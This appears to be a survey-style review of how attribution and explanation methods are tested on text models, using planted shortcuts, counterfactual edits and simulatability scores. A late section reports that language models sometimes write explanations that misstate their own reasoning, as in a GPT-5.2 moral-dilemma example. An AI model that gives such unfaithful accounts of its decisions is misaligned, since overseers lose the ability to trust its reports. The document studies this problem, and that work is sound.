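A test with real names is closer to the problem of highlighted entities. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They first edited the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones.

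The names had a large effect even though they appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor's name to 54.3% with the name linked to negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name linked to positive reviews.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the name's attribution score in two versions of the same review, one with the planted name and one with a random name of the same length and gender. A method that highlights every name would give both names about the same score and fail the test. Finding the planted name near the top of a map would be weaker evidence, because the method might rank any name that high.

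LIME and a new method from Eshuijs and colleagues both separated the planted names from the random ones better than integrated gradients did. The new method finds the attention heads that push the model towards a label and traces their output back to the words they attend to. The scores for the two kinds of name overlapped about as little with LIME as with the new method, but the new method put them further apart. It had an advantage, since Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after finding that such heads process planted names in these models.

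We know less about individual predictions here than in the tests with artificial markers. More than half of the positive reviews with the misleading name still got the right label, so the name probably mattered less in some reviews than in others. A faithful method should give the name a lower score where it mattered less, but some of those lower scores would count against the method in the comparison.

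### A planted name for extractive question answering

All of these planted shortcuts are for text classification. There doesn't appear to be a published test that plants an entity in extractive question-answering data and checks whether attribution maps find it, but the design carries over fairly easily:

1. Choose SQuAD passages with two candidates of the type the question asks for, and invent two names, say "Tarvo" and "Melk", that occur nowhere in the data.
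2. Insert "Tarvo" shortly before one candidate, chosen at random, as in "According to Tarvo, the Broncos practiced at Stanford University." Label that candidate as the answer, whatever the question asks.
3. Insert "Melk" just as often and just as close to the candidates, but with no connection to the label.
4. Train BERT on a mixture of these passages and ordinary SQuAD.
5. Draw maps for new passages, leave the words of both candidates out of the ranking, and count how often "Tarvo" comes first and how often it ranks above "Melk".

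The trained model should choose the candidate marked by "Tarvo" almost every time. A BERT model trained only on ordinary SQuAD should choose it about half the time, because it will usually pick the real answer, which "Tarvo" marks in half the passages. Moving "Tarvo" to the other candidate should change the trained model's answer, and moving "Melk" should not. These checks keep both candidates in the passage, so they avoid the problem with deleting the answer.

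A map that highlights only the answer would do no better than chance, because every word left in the ranking has the same score. A map can still pass if the answer is its brightest part. Integrated gradients would pass on the constructed example, because the cue ranks first once the candidates are left out. The planted name's score relative to the answer's is also worth reporting, since readers may overlook a pale word.

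Comparing "Melk" with "Tarvo" helps catch two misleading results, because a method that highlights unfamiliar names in general, or one that spreads credit to any word near the answer, would rank the two names about equally high.

A second model would test whether a method produces an answer-only map when that map is right. We would train it on data in which "Tarvo" is itself the answer to every question about a passage that contains it. To confirm that the model had learned this, we could change the question and check that the answer stayed the same. A faithful map of this model should highlight "Tarvo" and little else. If a method highlights only the answer for both models, readers can't use its maps to distinguish a model that used a cue from one that ignored the question.

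Unlike the Broncos question, this version doesn't require the model to connect the question to the passage. In a harder version, "Tarvo" would mark one candidate and "Melk" the other, and the question would end with "according to Tarvo?" or "according to Melk?" The model would have to match the name in the question with the same name in the passage, and a good map should highlight the name in both places.

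Even then, an invented name is a simpler signal than the word "practiced", so a method that finds the name might still miss subtler cues. If it misses the name, it will probably miss those cues too.

### Finding the source of a copied answer

Models that generate their answers can be tested with another kind of known explanation. Basu and colleagues changed a passage to put the Space Needle in New York. When the model answered "New York", they knew it had copied those words from the passage.

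They call the parts of the network that do this copying a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. To check whether the circuit matters for passages other than their own, they cut its direct connections to the output and tested the model on other datasets. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the answers in passages with different ones, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.12.

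They then used one attention head from the circuit as an attribution method, called AttnAttrib. For each token the model generates, the method selects the sentence in the passage that receives the highest attention value from this head. It ranks the selected sentences by those values and returns the top few. This takes no extra computation, because the model produces the attention values while it answers.

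Basu and colleagues compared AttnAttrib with four alternatives: asking the model to cite its source, asking it again after it had answered, finding the sentence most similar to the answer, and using gradients. They report that AttnAttrib generally did better on several extractive datasets, with an F1 about 20% higher on simpler HotpotQA questions. It did worse on harder questions. For Llama-3-8B, F1 fell from 0.59 on questions with one reasoning step to 0.51 with two and 0.43 with five. On yes/no comparison questions, F1 was 0.14, but it rose to 0.48 when the prompt asked the model to include supporting words from the passage in its answer.

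The yes/no result suggests that this evaluation has much the same blind spot as QUACKIE. The head attends to text the model is copying, and when the answer is just "yes", the model has nothing to copy. On ordinary questions, the head finds the answer, and the method returns the whole sentence containing it, which usually includes the cue. "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University" would count as a success even if the head gave no attention to "practiced".

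The scores on multi-step questions don't rule this out. If a question has two supporting sentences and a method returns only the one with the answer, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. So a score of 0.51 isn't evidence that the method finds the sentence that leads to the answer.

This head is also unlikely to reveal the cue because of how Basu and colleagues looked for the circuit. They mainly searched for components that directly affect the output, but whatever directs the head to Stanford instead of San Jose State must act earlier in the network. They did extract some components that influence the circuit in Llama-3-8B, but found no use for them in attribution and left a fuller study for later.

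In one of their more demanding examples, the answer "Russia" occurs several times in the passage, and AttnAttrib selects the occurrence that answers the question. A program that only searched the passage for the answer's text couldn't do this reliably. Such a program would be a useful baseline for any test that counts a hit when the marked text contains the answer, and passages with repeated answers would show which methods beat it.

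A map whose highest-scoring word is "practiced" would fail the test in *AttnLRP*, but it would at least pass under QUACKIE and the sentence scores of Basu and colleagues.

### When the model already knows the answer

A generative model can also answer from memory, which makes it harder to say what the right explanation is. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by controlling what the model had learned. They fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back another. They wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context had three segments from the training collection and three from the held-back one.

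Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods to each model before and after fine-tuning. The segment rankings changed considerably, with agreement between the before and after rankings ranging from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. For the three methods that measure how the response's probability changes when text is removed, scores tended to fall after fine-tuning. They also adapted all four methods to predict which collection each segment came from. The best result was 0.52, against 0.5 for guessing.

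Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures the effect of removing the passage, a low score is correct when the model would now give the same answer without it. Trinh and colleagues also know less than the researchers who planted markers, because they know which collection a segment came from but not whether the model used it to answer a particular question.

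Their results also support Ju and colleagues' criticism of deletion tests. AttriBoT, which estimates the effect of removing one segment at a time, often did best when the score was how much the response's probability fell after removing the top segment. But TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons when the score was whether the top segments helped the original model answer correctly.

For a question about the Broncos, a method based on removal may therefore barely highlight the Stanford sentence. Basu and colleagues found that attention can have the opposite problem. They put a false answer in the passage, which helps to tell the two cases apart.

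## Predicting the model's behaviour on edited passages

Swapping "Panthers" and "Broncos" in the Super Bowl passage changes the right answer from Stanford University to San Jose State. A useful attribution map of the original passage would help someone predict whether the model's answer changes too. Ye, Nair and Durrett judge attribution methods by this standard in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. They edit facts or add sentences instead of blanking out words, so a map can't do well just by highlighting the answer.

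### A film question in four versions

The test has four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares two facts in the passage.
2. Write realistic edits to one example that would show whether the hypothesis is true.
3. Run the model on the edited versions and record whether its answer changes.
4. Predict that result using only the attribution map of the unedited example.

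One HotpotQA question is about two films, and the right answer is yes because the passage describes both as documentaries. Ye and colleagues replaced "documentary" with "romance" for the first film only, the second only, and both. A model that compares the films should answer no to all three edited versions, but theirs still answered yes.

Integrated gradients and differentiable masking had given high scores to "documentary" in both places, so a reader of either map would think the model had compared the two descriptions. A third method, which scores pairs of words, linked the prediction to words in the question and gave little weight to "documentary". Only this third map fitted what the model did, although it looks like a worse explanation.

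So a map can highlight the right cue and still mislead. A person would also highlight "documentary", so the two misleading maps would score well in a comparison with human rationales.

Whether those two maps are false depends on what they compare the word with. Integrated gradients compares "documentary" with a blank. The word may well make "yes" more probable than a blank would, while "romance" raises the probability just as much. The map would then correctly show the effect of replacing the word with a blank but wrongly predict the effect of the edit. The test also records only whether the answer changed, so a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.60 would count as no change.

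Ye and colleagues admit that their edits are not entirely realistic, since a romance film about smoking is unlikely. But the edited text is still a normal passage, unlike one with words blanked out.

### Scores for pairs of words

A pairwise attribution scores each pair of words, such as "where" and "Stanford", so it can show which question words the model matched with which passage words.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, compute pair scores by applying integrated gradients to BERT's attention weights instead of its word embeddings. Let A hold the attention weights and let F be the target:

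$$\mathrm{Attr}(A)=A\odot\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means each attention weight is multiplied by its own integral. At α = 0, no position attends to any other, and at α = 1 the attention is normal. A link gets a high score if its weight is large and the target is sensitive to that weight as α rises from 0 to 1. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, which takes about a second for 128 tokens on the smaller BERT.

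Attribution scores can differ a lot from the raw attention weights. In one example, BERT classified the relation between two sentences as a contradiction. The separator token had large attention weights but received little attribution. Most of the attribution went to the links between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second.

Hao and colleagues also used the pair scores to find word patterns on which BERT relied too heavily. For pairs in one dataset where the second sentence follows from the first, adding a single pattern to the first sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8%. Pair scores can therefore help predict the effect of an edit, although inserting a pattern to fool the model is less realistic than changing a film's genre.

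In the constructed example with two candidates and one cue, suppose the answer, "Stanford", gets its 3 points for being a place through a single attention link to "where", and its 2 points from the cue through a single link to "practiced". A pairwise map would then give 3 to the pair "where" and "Stanford", and 2 to the pair "practiced" and "Stanford". Integrated gradients on the passage words gave 4 to the answer and 1 to the cue. Both maps divide the same 5 points, but the pairwise map separates the points for matching the answer type from those for the cue.

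In a real network, a word's effect usually passes through several layers, and Ye and colleagues think the formula handles this badly. The attention weights in a higher layer depend on what the lower layers compute. If the method halves every weight, the higher layers end up with weights they would never have computed from the altered output of the lower layers. This may distort the gradients, especially for links in the lower layers.

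Their fix is to change one layer at a time. For layer ℓ,

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_\ell)=A_\ell\odot\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F_{/\ell}(\alpha A_\ell)}{\partial A_\ell}\,d\alpha$$

where F<sub>/ℓ</sub> means that the method sets only the attention in layer ℓ and the model computes the other layers as usual. The score for a pair of words is the sum of its scores over all heads and layers.

Suppose "Broncos" affects "practiced" in layer 3, and "practiced" passes this on to "Stanford" in layer 8. The result is a gain of 2 points that requires both links. Scaling the two layers together gives each link 1 point, while the layer-wise version scales them separately and gives each link the full 2 points. The layer-wise version is therefore less likely to miss a link in a long chain, but its scores add up to 4 when the actual gain is 2. Its scores satisfy completeness within each layer, but not across the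 whole network.

The original method may already have worked much like this. Hao and colleagues explain it using a single layer, and describe its starting point as one where tokens don't attend to each other "in a layer". Ye and colleagues describe the method as scaling all the layers together, and test that version as the original.

Both versions also leave out any part of the score that is already present when the attention is off. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors, objects that attention attribution assumes a neutral starting point, while residual connections and other attention heads can stay active there. For example, if "Stanford" gets 3 points from its own embedding, without using the question, no pair receives those points.

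Attention attribution assigns no credit to the answer's direct path to its own score, which may help a reader who wants to know why the model chose Stanford over San Jose State. Its starting point resembles the baseline that keeps both candidates and blanks out only the cue.

In upper layers, pair scores have the same weakness as word scores. A strong link from "practiced" to "Stanford" in these layers may carry information that originally came from "Broncos".

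### Three tests on HotpotQA and SQuAD

Ye and colleagues ran their test in three settings with RoBERTa models. In each, they reduced the map to a single number, such as the total score of the words they planned to edit, and predicted the model's behaviour from whether this number was above a threshold. For pairwise methods, a word's score was the sum of the scores of all pairs that contain it.

Most yes/no questions in HotpotQA ask whether two things both have some property or share one. For "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?", the passage describes one astronaut as German and the other as French. Using either word for either astronaut gives four versions of the passage, including the original. The researchers looked through 61 questions to get 50 such sets, skipping those whose passage had no explicit word to swap. They hypothesized that the model compares the two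 properties, and counted this as true for a set if any edit changed the model's answer. This happened in 52% of the sets. In the rest, the model gave the same answer for all four versions, even though the correct answer differed between them.

**Two-step questions.** A bridge question in HotpotQA has a main part, such as "What government position is held by the woman", and a clause that identifies the person or thing it is about. For this question, the strongest link on the layer-wise map was between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador" in the passage. This suggested that the model was selecting any government position without using the clause that identifies the woman.

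Ye and colleagues tested the model by adding a sentence to the passage saying that Hillary Clinton had served as United States secretary of state. The right answer stayed the same, but the model changed its answer to "United States secretary". A word-level map could have highlighted "United States Ambassador" whether or not the model used the whole question. The pairwise map was more informative because it showed which question words the answer was linked to.

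They did the same for 50 questions, adding two sentences for each, and the answer changed for 56% of the questions. They based their predictions on the main part's share of the question's total attribution. A high share meant that the model was probably ignoring the rest of the question and would be easy to mislead.

The third test used Jia and Liang's misleading sentences from Adversarial SQuAD. It kept only questions with more than three valid misleading sentences, which left 276 sets and 1,506 examples. The researchers predicted that the model would resist all the misleading sentences for a question if the map gave high scores to the names and numbers in that question. In "What Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50", these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". In one failure, the map linked the prediction to "what typeface" and gave little weight to the name "ABC" in the question,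 and a misleading sentence changed the answer.

A highlighted name in the question can be a good sign, because it suggests that the model checks who or what the question is about. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* relied on the same idea when it looked for question words that QANet ignored.

The table gives prediction accuracy in percent, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen set where the hypothesis was true gets a more favourable score than one where it was false, so 50 is no better than guessing. Archipelago, another pairwise method, measures how a few words interact by masking everything else.

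| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no questions | Two-step questions | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| Differentiable masking | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
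| Archipelago | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

### How much the accuracies show

The layer-wise method has the highest accuracy in all three settings, but its lead is large only on yes/no questions. On two-step questions, it scores 78% to SHAP's 76%, a difference of one set out of 50. On adversarial SQuAD, it leads LIME by about six sets out of 276 and does no better than ordinary attention attribution.

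With 50 sets, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Ye and colleagues tested the differences between methods by resampling their data. On yes/no questions, the layer-wise method was significantly better than every other method. On two-step questions, its advantage over SHAP, integrated gradients and ordinary attention attribution was not significant.

Pairwise methods have a clear advantage over word-level methods in the setting least like extractive question answering. The answer there, "yes", is not a span in the passage, so attribution can't concentrate on the answer's words. In the two settings where the model does select a span, the best pairwise method beats the best word-level method by only 2 to 3 points.

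The accuracies are also somewhat too high, because Ye and colleagues chose the threshold for each method that gave the best accuracy on the same sets. On yes/no questions, for example, the model's confidence has an AUC of 49.8, so overall it ranks the sets no better than chance, yet its best threshold still gives an accuracy of 64%. That makes 64% a more realistic baseline for an uninformative score on the yes/no test than 52%. The layer-wise method still has clearly the highest AUC on yes/no questions, and AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

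Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise methods generally suit reading comprehension better than word-level ones. Their table supports this for attention attribution, but not for pairwise methods as a whole. Archipelago also scores pairs, and it did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in all three settings. Ye and colleagues note that masking nearly all of the input can leave meaningless text in a task like this. Ordinary attention attribution also did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on yes/no questions.

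The rules that turn a map into a prediction are handmade, so low accuracy may come from the rule rather than the map. Differentiable masking did poorly on yes/no questions because it gave high scores to many words, as expected from a method that decides which words to keep. Adding up those scores may be a bad way to use it, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that another rule might work better. They also designed the rules, the edits and the method that performed best, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

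Some of the handwritten material has flaws. One two-step question asks what goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted to be in 1992. The passage printed in the paper gives his father as Manuel Neuer instead of Peter Schmeichel, so it doesn't properly support the second step.

Ye and colleagues also found that shuffling the paragraphs often changed the model's answer. They suspect that the model had learned where answers tend to occur, such as in the first paragraph, and say that current attribution methods can't show this.

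Position can also bias the maps themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested four highlighting methods on models that generate their answers, and all four had strong positional biases when the context contained several documents.

### What an answer-only map can predict

Ye and colleagues did not test a map that highlights only the answer, but their rules determine how it would perform. On adversarial SQuAD, the prediction depends on the scores of names and numbers in the question. An answer-only map scores these words zero in every example, so no threshold can separate the questions where the model withstands the attack from those where it fails. The map can therefore be right for at most 52.1% of the sets, by predicting the more common outcome every time. On two-step questions, the rule would divide zero by zero.

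The map that highlights the answer does well on deletion tests, but it predicts the model's behaviour on these edited passages no better than a constant guess, because the researchers never edit the answer. Predicting whether the model will work on a different passage requires scores for the words that may differ.

Even when a cue is very faint on the map, its score can help predict whether the model uses it. In the constructed example, integrated gradients gives the cue 1 point if the model uses it and 0 if it doesn't. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two models perfectly, however similar their maps look to a reader. This may be how word-level methods reach 72% or more on some of these tests, since the threshold can be set at whatever score best separates the cases. On a real map, the difference also has to be larger than the ordinary variation in scores between passages.

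The Broncos passage shows how the test could work on an ordinary SQuAD question. One hypothesis is that the model uses the team's name. If "Broncos" and "Panthers" are swapped in the passage, a model that uses the name should change its answer to San Jose State, while a model that always picks the second university would still answer Stanford. The prediction should then use the score for "Broncos" on the original map.

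But a model that picks the first place name after "Broncos" would also pass this test. A second edit could catch it by reordering the sentence to read "The Broncos stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott and practiced at Stanford University." Like the first edit, this one keeps every candidate answer in the passage. The right answer is unchanged, but the shortcut now gives the Marriott as the answer. The attribution score for "practiced" should predict which models still answer correctly.

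The researchers can't tell from one passage whether a map predicts the model's behaviour well, so they would need many passages, each with its own set of edits. They would also have to choose the edits before looking at the maps, or they might write edits that happen to suit one method.

### Phrases and written explanations

Later researchers have applied the idea of prediction to other kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a comparison, first published in 2025, of explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. BERT and BART, a related model that can also generate text, classified pairs of texts, for example by deciding whether the evidence supports a claim. Layer-wise attention attribution was one of the methods for word pairs. An algorithm formed the phrase pairs by grouping words with strong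 links between the two texts.

The study then trained a second model to predict the first model's output. The second model received the same input with the explanation marked in it, and the study compared its F1 score with that of a model given no explanation. Each explanation format highlighted about the same number of words.

Phrase pairs raised F1 by 1.8 to 7.9 points. They were the most helpful format in nine of twelve comparisons according to the study's text, or ten according to its detailed tables. When the study added the explanation at the end of the input instead of marking the words, phrase pairs were the most helpful in eight of twelve.

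Scoring pairs of single words had no clear advantage. With marked words, layer-wise attention attribution helped more than word-level integrated gradients in two comparisons and less in two. This is consistent with the results on yes/no questions, because the second model had to reproduce a prediction on the same text rather than predict the effect of an edit. But it is another reason to doubt that scoring pairs is enough to make a map more useful.

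The same study found that the formats did quite differently on deletion. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons and word pairs in the other five, so phrase pairs never came first. The study attributes this to phrases including words that don't directly contribute to the prediction. For the Broncos question, a phrase pair linking "Where did the Broncos practice" to "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University" would be easy to understand, but deleting it would also remove words the model didn't need. The study did not test extractive question answering.

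Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied a similar test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. Other language models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

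$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the score is one third.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The two questions in a pair came from real records and usually differed in one or two details. Explanations improved predictions for every model, with scores from 11% to about 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points.

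Better prediction doesn't prove that the explanations describe how the models reached their answers. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. So most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to the first model's reasoning. A plausible explanation can help with prediction because the models tend to use similar criteria.

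Some explanations were also badly misleading. For 5 to 15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. With the men and women swapped, the model chose to swerve into the men.

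These are written explanations of yes-or-no decisions, mostly about data from tables, so the percentages can't be applied to attribution maps. Mayne and colleagues consider longer free-text answers an open problem for their measure. Comparing predictions made with and without an explanation would still be a useful addition to the tests on HotpotQA and SQuAD. The predicting models receive the original answer in both cases, so an explanation that only repeats it should score close to zero, as should an attribution map that highlights only the predicted span.
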